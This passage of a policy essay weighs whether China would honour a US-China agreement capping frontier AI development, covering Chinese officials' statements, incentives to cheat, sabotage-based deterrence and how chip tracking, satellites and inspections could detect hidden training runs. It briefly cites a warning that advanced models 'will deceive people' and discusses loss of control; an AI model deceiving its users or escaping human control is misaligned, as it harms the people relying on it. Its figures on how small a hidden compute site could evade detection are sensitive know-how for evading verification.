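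Several senior officials have talked about this danger, and *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects their statements. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning a large, obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI campaigns for an international halt and chose the quotations to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate, so they aren't a balanced sample.

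Chinese scientists have been blunter. Andrew Yao, one of the country's most eminent computer scientists, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said in April 2026 that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. Both help lead China's AI safety institute. But Lee (2026) judges in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that people who worry about such risks have far less power in China than the security and industrial ministries.

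Terrorists and criminals are a more immediate shared problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that someone could misuse a model to cause a catastrophe anywhere, whether a company built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen. It wrote this after Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* explains that neither country can solve the problem alone, because if the United States restricted access to its most dangerous models and China didn't, terrorists could get equivalent ones from China, and vice versa.

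Chinese leaders probably fear that terrorist groups could misuse AI. In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu warned the UN Security Council about this, according to Concordia AI. Bessent has named keeping powerful models away from such groups as an aim of the talks with China. But this fear is mostly a reason to guard models and be careful about releasing them. A well-guarded military model wouldn't help terrorists, so Beijing could take the threat seriously and still build one in secret.

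The Communist Party also fears any power it doesn't control. The best evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. He wrote it for a Chinese cybersecurity magazine, so he had less reason to tell foreigners what they wanted to hear. According to Lee, he listed six kinds of AI risk and started with political security. He warned that hostile forces might use fake recordings and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership, tighter control of information and more home-grown technology, but not slower development.

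The Party's well-documented fear is mainly about what people might do with AI. It could easily come to fear AI itself, because the Party wouldn't control a system that no human controls. Even then, it might not comply fully. It could forbid private companies to build the most powerful systems and give the work to a secret state project that it trusted more.

Finally, China is seven or eight months behind the United States, so it should welcome a rule that stops the leader. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, China would be the most likely to lose. China may also have a more concrete reason to worry about American AI. Imran Khalid, in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), cites a June report that the US National Security Agency was preparing Mythos for offensive cyber operations.

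But there is little sign that Beijing reasons this way. When American company heads called for a slowdown in September 2026, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea, and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Trump said China, like him, wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. A government that expected to lose the race should have been more interested. Perhaps Beijing thought the offer wasn't serious, since Trump had rejected it and Amodei wanted to keep the chip controls. It may also expect to catch up.

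### Why it might cheat anyway

The military advantage from cheating could be enormous. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. China's armed forces have long wanted AI. "Intelligentization", their word for building AI into warfare, became an official goal in 2019. Lee finds little evidence of arguments for restraint in public military doctrine.

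Economic gain is a weaker reason to break a capability limit. China's "AI+" plan aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. A cap on training new models needn't prevent AI from spreading through the economy in this way. Models were already good enough for a lot of useful work by the spring of 2026. Geopolitechs reported that the best American models then solved 79.2 percent of the problems on a popular test of software repair, and the best Chinese models solved 78.8 percent.

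China also badly wants to stop depending on American technology. In December 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Beijing told customs officers not to admit the chips and told companies to hold their orders. Khalid concludes that China won't trade away self-sufficiency. The episode also shows that Beijing will give up computing power in the short term for a goal it considers more important, though it has not yet done so for safety.

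Doubt about catastrophic risk would make cheating easier, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger won't fear its own secret project. The Geopolitechs article gives a first-hand account of unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts. The Americans mostly wanted to discuss loss of control and other catastrophes, while Chinese policymakers and companies were more concerned with chip restrictions, censorship rules and copyright. Some Chinese experts asked why the Americans, if they were so worried, didn't regulate their own companies first.

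This may be changing. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading state think tank, warned in an essay that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the essay and the views of several Chinese scholars. They want incident reporting, shared testing methods and "red lines" for nuclear command. In this summary, none of them proposes a cap on how powerful models may become. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls even a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic.

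Chinese strategists' suspicion of arms control, which McGuire described, is mainly a reason to stay out of an agreement, but it could lead to cheating if China signed under pressure. Salib wants Washington to threaten China's trade to get a deal. A government that accepted terms under that threat might feel no more bound by them than Germany felt by the Treaty of Versailles.

### Why being behind can support either conclusion

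Whether China's position in the AI race makes it more likely to comply depends on how its leaders expect the race to go. If they expect the American lead to grow, perhaps because AI is speeding up AI research, a mutual limit protects them. Getting caught cheating would restart a race they expect to lose, which is a heavy penalty. If they expect to catch up soon, the limit only delays them, and the prospect of restarting the race would hardly deter them from cheating, because they expect to win it.

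China's incentive to cheat also depends on the form of the limit. Under a fixed cap set at the level of today's best American models, China could keep advancing legally until it reached the cap. It would have almost no reason to cheat until then, so a year of perfect compliance would be very weak evidence of its intentions. If both countries instead had to slow down in proportion, China would have a reason to cheat from the first day.

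China would also be cheating from behind. A country in the lead extends that lead as soon as it cheats, but China would have to work in secret for months just to catch up with the United States, which could discover the cheating in that time. Catching up might be enough for Beijing, though, because it may want security from American AI more than dominance.

Nobody outside the leadership knows which future Beijing expects. Bessent said in May 2026 that China was "substantially behind", according to Geopolitechs. Most studies available that month suggested the gap was narrowing. McGuire wants to persuade China to accept limits by widening the gap again. If that worked, Beijing would have more reason to value an agreement, but it would also have faced years of American efforts to hold it back.

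### Could threats of sabotage keep both sides honest?

No world police force would punish a country for breaking an AI agreement, so the other party would have to do it. The mildest serious response would be to resume the race to build more powerful AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the harsher response of sabotaging the rival's AI project.

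Under the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, each country spies on the other's AI projects. If one seems about to gain an overwhelming lead, the other first warns it, then sabotages it secretly, for example by corrupting a training run. If that fails, it moves on to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Each country knows that its own bid for dominance would probably be stopped, so neither makes one.

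MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation, unlike nuclear deterrence. The attacker strikes before the dangerous system exists, and it doesn't matter whether the victim can prove who did it. MAIM doesn't need a treaty, although Hendrycks and Khoja think it could help enforce one. They argue that wary governments won't agree to halt development unless they can both detect a violation and stop it.

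One criticism is that the penalty for cheating may be too small. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who point out that a country loses its project whether it gives it up voluntarily or a rival destroys it. If sabotage only takes away what the country would have given up by complying, L in the earlier formula is close to zero, and cheating is worth trying unless failure is almost certain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a cheating country would also have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would reveal its hostile intentions. That adds something to the penalty, but only if the rival is then willing to go beyond sabotage.

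The countries may also misread each other. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold recalls that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. R1 owed much of its success to better algorithms, which satellites can't photograph. Washington might miss a real breakthrough for the same reason. It might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Worse, each country might strike early because it expected the other to.

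It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully automated AI research, which they expect would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Outsiders would find it hard to tell when that line had been crossed, particularly now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies.

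China might not dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 policy under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They suggest that Chinese leaders could prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives precedents for sabotage, including Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. But neither Germany nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

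The danger would grow if data centres became better protected. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects could resist hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only remaining threat. MAIM gives governments a reason to build that protection and to hide their projects, which would also make an agreement harder to verify. The threat of sabotage could make a cautious government hesitate to cheat, but it can't replace inspections, because a country has to find a project before it can attack it.

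Another RAND proposal would instead reduce the advantage of reaching AGI first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the race to a belief that whoever comes first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It proposes making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's success. If the United States and China could both survive coming second, each would gain less by cheating and have less to fear from the other's cheating.

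### Why should Beijing trust Washington?

Beijing may have reason to doubt American promises, though Americans who doubt China's seldom consider this. The United States has withdrawn from several major agreements, and China had a stake in the three best-known.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States withdrew the following June. China wasn't a party to the treaty, but it had strongly opposed the withdrawal because American missile defences could make its small nuclear arsenal less effective.

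The Iran nuclear deal is a more worrying precedent for a country considering inspections. China helped to negotiate the 2015 agreement, under which Iran limited its nuclear work and admitted inspectors in exchange for sanctions relief. President Trump pulled out in May 2018, although the inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He had long argued that the deal was too weak, since many of its limits would expire and it didn't cover missiles. Iran's compliance did not protect it from renewed American sanctions, which also hit Chinese companies that bought its oil.

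The third case is the Paris Agreement on climate change, which Presidents Obama and Xi joined together in September 2016. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 under President Biden, and left again in January 2026.

In all three cases the United States left openly, whereas Americans expect China to cheat in secret. China would know if Washington quit an AI agreement, but it couldn't recover the time it had lost by holding back. Senate ratification might not help much, since the Senate had approved the missile treaty and Bush left it without asking Congress.

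Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese observers fear Congress or a future president could undo a deal after China had made real concessions, and then use the same arrangements to accuse China of being "non-compliant". They also think the United States tends to seek negotiations when its technological lead is small and to rely on pressure when its lead is large.

The chip controls of November 2026 added to the distrust. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on "remote access" to American AI technology. CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) reports that data centres anywhere in the world will need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia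 and three other countries from which the department feared chips were reaching China.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In these statements, neither ministry named a specific promise that Washington had broken. The rule may not have violated any agreement, but it made it easier for Chinese officials to believe that the United States wanted to talk about safety while holding China back.

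State-linked commentators had already made that argument. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports cooperation on incidents and testing but says China won't accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States has written alone.

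American writers sometimes give Chinese officials reason to worry. China Books Review's *Before parity* urges Washington to use its "narrow window" to shape international norms before China catches up. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes McGuire's aim of "some constraints on China's development of AI" in exchange for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". A suspicious official in Beijing would notice that only the American constraints are described as modest.

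Beijing's fear of containment is reasonable, since US export controls are meant to slow Chinese AI. The fear also lets Beijing refuse any limit without saying whether it would accept a fair one. Washington hasn't offered to restrain the United States just as much, which is the only way to test how sincere Beijing's objection is.

This distrust extends to verification. Some Chinese experts think that joint testing could become a cover for spying on China's leading AI companies, and they would probably treat deep access to a model's inner workings as a red line, according to Geopolitechs. In January 2026, Washington required American chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, which heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, according to a commentary from Fudan University. China might therefore resist inspections even if it had nothing to hide, and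 Americans would struggle to tell whether it was cheating.

### How the fear of cheating can cause it

An agreement can fail even if both governments would prefer mutual restraint. As in the stag hunt, doubt about whether the other side will comply can be enough to make a government defect.

Suppose the United States signs but isn't sure of China, so it tightens chip controls and keeps a large reserve of computing power ready. Chinese officials remember the American withdrawal from the Iran deal and think Washington is preparing to leave this one too. They move some chips to a protected site and keep a research team together. American spies discover the site. It looks like the start of a secret project, so Washington prepares to race, which confirms Beijing's fears. Each step was a precaution, but by the end both countries are breaking the spirit of the agreement and possibly its terms.

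Cai describes the same problem in the present competition, where the harder each side seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become. Thorbecke quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects that leaders who can't see what the other side is doing will "understandably assume the worst". American politicians already do. When Semafor asked Senator Richard Blumenthal about a channel with Beijing on AI, he replied, "I'm not sure that China is a trustworthy partner." Chinese scholars hear American leaders talk about winning the race and draw a similar conclusion about the United States.

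If China's motive for cheating were mainly greed, better inspections and heavier penalties would be the right response. If it were mainly fear, penalties alone could make things worse, and Washington would also have to show that it was complying. The available evidence fits a mixture of the two, so an agreement would need to let Chinese inspectors check American data centres as thoroughly as Americans checked Chinese ones. American companies and security agencies might dislike these inspections as much as Beijing would dislike inspections of Chinese data centres.

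## Could the United States detect Chinese cheating?

The United States would probably notice if China openly built a data centre large enough to train a frontier model, but it would probably miss a small team testing new algorithms on a handful of chips. Its chance of detecting something in between, such as a training run in a disguised building, would depend heavily on whether China let inspectors in.

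Without inspectors, the United States would have to rely on national technical means (a state's own tools for watching others from outside, such as satellites and signal interception). American and Soviet arms treaties from the 1970s onwards allowed each side to use these tools and forbade the other to interfere with them. An AI agreement could include the same rule, but a chip is much harder to see from space than a missile silo.

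### What would have to be seen

A large training run is the easiest violation to spot because it uses tens of thousands of chips for months, and they need a lot of electricity and cooling.

Hidden chips are harder to find, because a crate of them looks like any other crate of computer equipment and the chips give off no heat until somebody switches them on. But few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory instead of searching for them later.

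Secret research leaves even less of a trace. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed the power of fewer than eight H100s to produce about half of the algorithmic improvements in two well-known models. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a standard unit of computing power. Scher works for MIRI, which wants a halt and so has good reason to hope that verification works, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

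Theft of model weights may be the hardest form of cheating to detect. If Chinese hackers copied the file containing an American company's frontier model, China would have the model without a training run, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. The best evidence of the theft would be on the American company's own computers, and Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state. A cap on training wouldn't forbid China to use the stolen model unless the agreement also limited which models a country may run. The United States could, however, improve security for its companies' weights without China's consent.

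### How many chips would a banned run need?

Suppose an agreement banned training runs as large as the biggest one publicly known. That run produced xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second. Chips don't reach that speed in training, because they spend time waiting for data and do some of the work in a slower, more precise format. If they average a fifth of it, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, or about 6.2 × 10²¹ in 180 days. The run would therefore need

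(5 × 10²⁶) / (6.2 × 10²¹) ≈ 80,000 chips.

Each H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice its chips' rating. A cheater running 80,000 H100s for six months would therefore need about 110 megawatts, as much as 90,000 American homes use. The cheater could instead use 40,000 chips for a year, but would then have to keep the secret for twice as long.

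The banned run would need 4 percent of China's estimated supply of AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has legally bought the equivalent of about 460,000 H100s, smuggled in 452,000 and made 904,000 itself, for a total of about 1.8 million. The estimate mostly covers chips acquired by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to make the equivalent of another 880,000 H100s in 2026, which would lower the share to about 3 percent.

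A frontier training run today might be much larger than Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, though companies now publish little about how much they use. The table compares the Grok 4 run with one five times as large.

| | 5 × 10²⁶ calculations | 2.5 × 10²⁷ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for 180 days (H100-equivalents) | 80,000 | 400,000 |
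| Power | 110 megawatts | 560 megawatts |
| Share of the 1.8 million chips in China | 4% | 22% |
| Share of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips | 12% | 61% |
| Share of Huawei's 2026 production | 9% | 45% |

China would struggle to take a fifth of its chips away from companies that need them without anybody noticing, but taking 4 percent, or 80,000 chips, would be much easier. To rule that out, the United States would need to know China's total almost exactly, and current estimates are far too imprecise. ChinaTalk's estimate, which includes about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That range is nearly 40 times as wide as the 80,000 chips inspectors would be looking for. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their own figures on Chinese computing as lower bounds because so much of the infrastructure is opaque.

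### What smuggling shows

Smuggled chips are a large part of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. First, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had uncovered, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, an American indictment accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. Epoch AI then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming about a quarter of diversion is detected. That fraction is based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it could plausibly be from 10 to 80 percent. Second, Epoch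 AI estimated how many dealers in China sell smuggled chips and how many chips each one sells. The two methods gave similar answers, about 530,000 and 700,000.

Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. CNAS (2025) found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese websites. The advertisements implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although sellers may have exaggerated.

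This supports the sceptics in one way, because the United States did not stop hundreds of thousands of chips from crossing borders in breach of its laws. An inspector who relied on manufacturers' records would also undercount China's chips, because those records show the smuggled ones going to buyers in other countries. If China declared only the chips it had bought legally or made itself, it could keep several times as many undeclared chips as the smaller run needs.

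However, a smuggler has to get past customs only once, while a secret data centre has to stay hidden the whole time it is running. Smugglers also had little to fear inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. An agreement could let China declare smuggled chips without penalty, so failing to declare them would itself be suspicious.

Chips made in China would be harder to track. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and three firms in South Korea and the United States supply the memory, so outsiders could track those chips fairly easily. Huawei's chips increasingly come from Chinese factories, where inspectors would need China's permission to count them. Eighty thousand H100-equivalents is only about five weeks of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Inspectors could check their count against the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the part that most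 limits Huawei's production, but Huawei has also stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory.

### Could a satellite find the building?

China already has a data centre about as large as the smaller run would need. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, more than that many H100s would, because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the site's growth in satellite photographs. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, when blurred colours on the cooling fans showed that the blades were turning. Two more were running by August 2026.

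American intelligence agencies have better satellites than Epoch AI does, so they would be very likely to find another building like Horinger. They would have plenty of time, because such a building takes about two years to complete. But nobody was hiding Horinger, where construction started with an official ceremony.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre must be for outsiders to be unable to detect it. A site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. One program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

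Those limits apply when the owner isn't trying to hide the building. If a state disguised it or divided the work among several smaller ones, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. The 80,000-chip run falls within that range, and the 400,000-chip run is far above it. They stress that their evidence on concealment is thin and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than outsiders can.

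Electricity records would help identify data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same amount of power day and night, while an office doesn't. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have steady demand too. The records belong to Chinese utilities, so the United States would have to steal them or persuade China to share them.

### Checking the chips that China declares

Most proposals begin by tracking chips and use satellites as a backup. Each country would declare its chips, inspectors would visit the data centres to count them, and cameras would show whether anyone removed them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that governments could start such inspections immediately if they agreed to them.

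A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from several servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second would show that the chip was less than 150 kilometres from the server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

Inspectors need to know how chips are used as well as where they are, because the same chips can serve customers legally or train a banned model. One way to check is to account for the chips' time. Suppose a declared data centre has 100,000 H100s. Over 180 days it has 432 million chip-hours available, and the smaller banned run would use about 346 million. If the operator can prove that 90 percent of the time went to permitted work, only 43 million chip-hours remain, too few for the run. The proof would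 be harder if China could divide the run among all its data centres. The run would then use only about 4 percent of the country's chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of them to rule it out.

Inspectors could test these records by repeating a random sample of the declared work on other computers to see if the results match. To keep the operator's code secret, they would do this in a small data centre that both governments trusted and had secured. Power meters could show whether chips recorded as idle were busy, and devices on the network cables could check whether the traffic matched the declared work.

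A simpler method is to limit the connections between chips. Large training runs require thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a few chips can answer a customer's question by themselves. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code.

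| Method | What it could reveal | Could governments use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large sites and some secret projects | Yes |
| Inspectors and cameras | Number of chips at declared sites | Yes, with the host's consent |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Yes, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Limits on connections between chips | Attempts to use declared chips for a large run | Probably, after minor changes to equipment |
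| Add-on devices that monitor chips | Whether chips are doing the declared work | No; an early estimate was under two years for one design |
| Repeating declared work | False records | No; it needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Security features built into chips | Location and use | Partly; current versions may not withstand a determined state |

The two-year estimate dates from late 2024, so governments could have had the add-on devices by now if they had tried hard. In June 2026 Scher still listed methods of checking how chips are used as needing significant research. *If you can't trust then verify*, an online post about a draft design for monitoring a rival's data centre, says many pieces need extensive work. On 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support developing such tools, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for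 the US & China to pace AI development*.

More money would probably help the United States detect cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance (2025)* finds that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It is much more pessimistic about verifying rules on AI inside weapons and other mobile devices, which suggests that the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen would be hard to verify.

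### Spies and whistleblowers

Insiders may be the best source of information about a site that satellites can't identify. A secret project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, and any of them could talk. Scher suggests copying an American financial regulator's scheme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family.

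That might persuade an employee of a private company. But an engineer on a Chinese military project would risk prison or worse, and might think it patriotic to keep quiet. American spying in China has also suffered since Beijing broke up much of the CIA's network there. And once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so there will be fewer who might talk.

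*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends using several methods together and describes six that are largely independent: security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each method had only a one-in-four chance of exposing a violation, and they were fully independent, the chance that all six would miss it would be 0.75⁶, or about 18 percent. The chance of detection would therefore be about 82 percent.

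The United States would be less likely to detect a hidden site. Devices attached to declared chips reveal little about undeclared ones, so detection might depend on the three methods that rely on people. The same arithmetic then gives a 58 percent chance of detection. That is probably too high, since a small, loyal and isolated team could evade all three methods at once. Whether a 58 percent chance would deter Beijing depends on the penalty.

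### Is there nothing to count?

AI chips are physical objects made in a few factories, and inspectors can count them more exactly than other governments could measure the tonnage of Japan's oversized cruiser under the 1922 naval treaty. R Street's objection that AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage is therefore wrong about hardware.

The objection is stronger as a criticism of what inspectors could learn from the count. A battleship is useful only for war, but a chip can be used for anything from editing photographs to training a dangerous model. Inspectors who count chips can learn what a country could do with them, but not what it is doing.

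Sceptics also argue that lawful and unlawful research look alike. This is largely true from the outside, since both involve the same people writing similar code on the same kind of chips. Inside a declared company, inspectors could tell them apart more often. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including AI systems that read a company's code and report only suspected violations, and resident auditors like those at American nuclear power plants. Inspectors could also examine every large training run on declared chips for unfamiliar techniques. A secret laboratory then couldn't use a discovery on the country's biggest clusters without revealing it to the inspectors.

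These methods do little against a laboratory that inspectors don't know about, which Scher considers the hardest problem. However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail at full scale, so a secret team would eventually have to test its best ideas on more chips, which would make it easier to find.

Even the difference between training a model and serving customers is less clear than it used to be. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforcing what works. Most of the computing for this training goes to generating answers, as it does when serving customers. An agreement that limited only traditional training would miss a growing part of what makes models more capable.

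### How better algorithms shrink the target

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so a violation needs fewer chips each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 80,000 chips today would take 40,000 after eight months, 10,000 after two years, and 1,250 after four years. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find has about 10,000 chips.

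The pace is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of 5 to 14 months, so after two years the run would need between about 3,000 and 24,000 chips. AI systems that help with research could speed up the pace. A ban on some research would slow it down, and so would companies keeping their work secret, because a hidden team would have less published research to learn from. Scher also cites evidence that some of the most important improvements help large runs much more than small ones.

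Whatever the exact rate, a fixed cap would gradually stop working. Negotiators could lower it, but that would make the inspectors' job even harder. Proposed caps already range from 10²⁷ calculations down to 10²⁴, and a six-month run at the lower figure would need only about 160 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would remain effective longer, because inspectors can watch each chip no matter how few a violation requires.

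So an agreement would be easiest to verify in its early years. Inspectors would make the best use of those years by finding the existing chips at the start, before a small hidden stock became enough for a dangerous model.

### How much inspection would either side accept?

Technical methods work only if governments allow them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals spend so much on weapons when they could agree to stay in the same relative position for less money. They think the main obstacle is that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that it exposes the country to attack, and sometimes no level of inspection does both. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Together these cases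 account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

Some Chinese experts worry that joint testing could become a cover for spying, and there is a precedent in Iraq. UN teams were looking for banned weapons there, but in January 1999, a month after the United States and Britain bombed the country, American officials acknowledged that spies had worked among the inspectors. A government might therefore fear inspectors even if it had little left to hide.

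AI makes this trade-off between transparency and security worse in some ways. The most convincing way to prove that a data centre isn't training a banned model would be to show inspectors everything on its chips, including customers' data, military work and the developer's best algorithms. The United States would have more to lose from this than China, because its methods are more advanced. A complete list of a country's data centres would also give rivals a list of targets, which matters if countries are already thinking about sabotaging each other's AI projects.

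Coe and Vaynman's argument also suggests looking for checks that reveal compliance and little else. Counting chips reveals a country's computing power but not its algorithms. Inspectors could verify limits on the cables between chips without reading any code. Devices that report only whether a rule has been broken would be better still, but each government would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with them.

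The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals can find such a compromise. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had eliminated 2,692 by 1991. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and visited declared bases at short notice.

Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile, part of which closely resembled the banned SS-20. American inspectors watched the gates, measured large loads and used X-rays to check what was inside, without needing to see the whole production line. Telling the two missiles apart is quite close to the problem of telling lawful chip use from unlawful use, and the negotiators solved it by having inspectors check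 one feature that distinguished them.

The treaty was easier to verify than an AI limit would be. It banned a whole class of missile, so finding even one proved a violation. Missiles are also large, and nobody could copy one over the internet. Both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so what inspectors learned left neither side defenceless.

Even so, in August 1987 the United States dropped its own proposal to let inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice. The Soviet Union had seemed willing to accept it, and American defence officials and companies worried about what Soviet inspectors would see at their sites. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later found that Russia had secretly developed a banned cruise missile. It announced this in 2014, though Russia denied it, and left the treaty in 2019. American intelligence found the missile without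 inspectors, but detection that slow would be too late for an AI agreement.

Another option is to exclude activities that can't be verified through acceptable inspections. In 1963 Washington and Moscow failed to agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests, so they banned tests everywhere else. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, calls this precedent required study for anyone designing limits on AI. An AI agreement could similarly cap large training runs and leave small experiments alone. But AI research would then continue in small laboratories, just as underground nuclear testing continued for decades after 1963.

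If the United States suspected a secret site, inspectors would need the right to inspect it on short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which both the United States and China have joined, lets members request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host can't refuse, but no member has ever requested such an inspection.

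## What would the United States lose if China cheated?

If the United States stopped developing AI while a secret Chinese project continued at half China's normal pace, an eight-month American lead would shrink to five months after half a year and disappear after sixteen months. Losing the lead could still be better than no agreement, because an open race is dangerous for the United States too.

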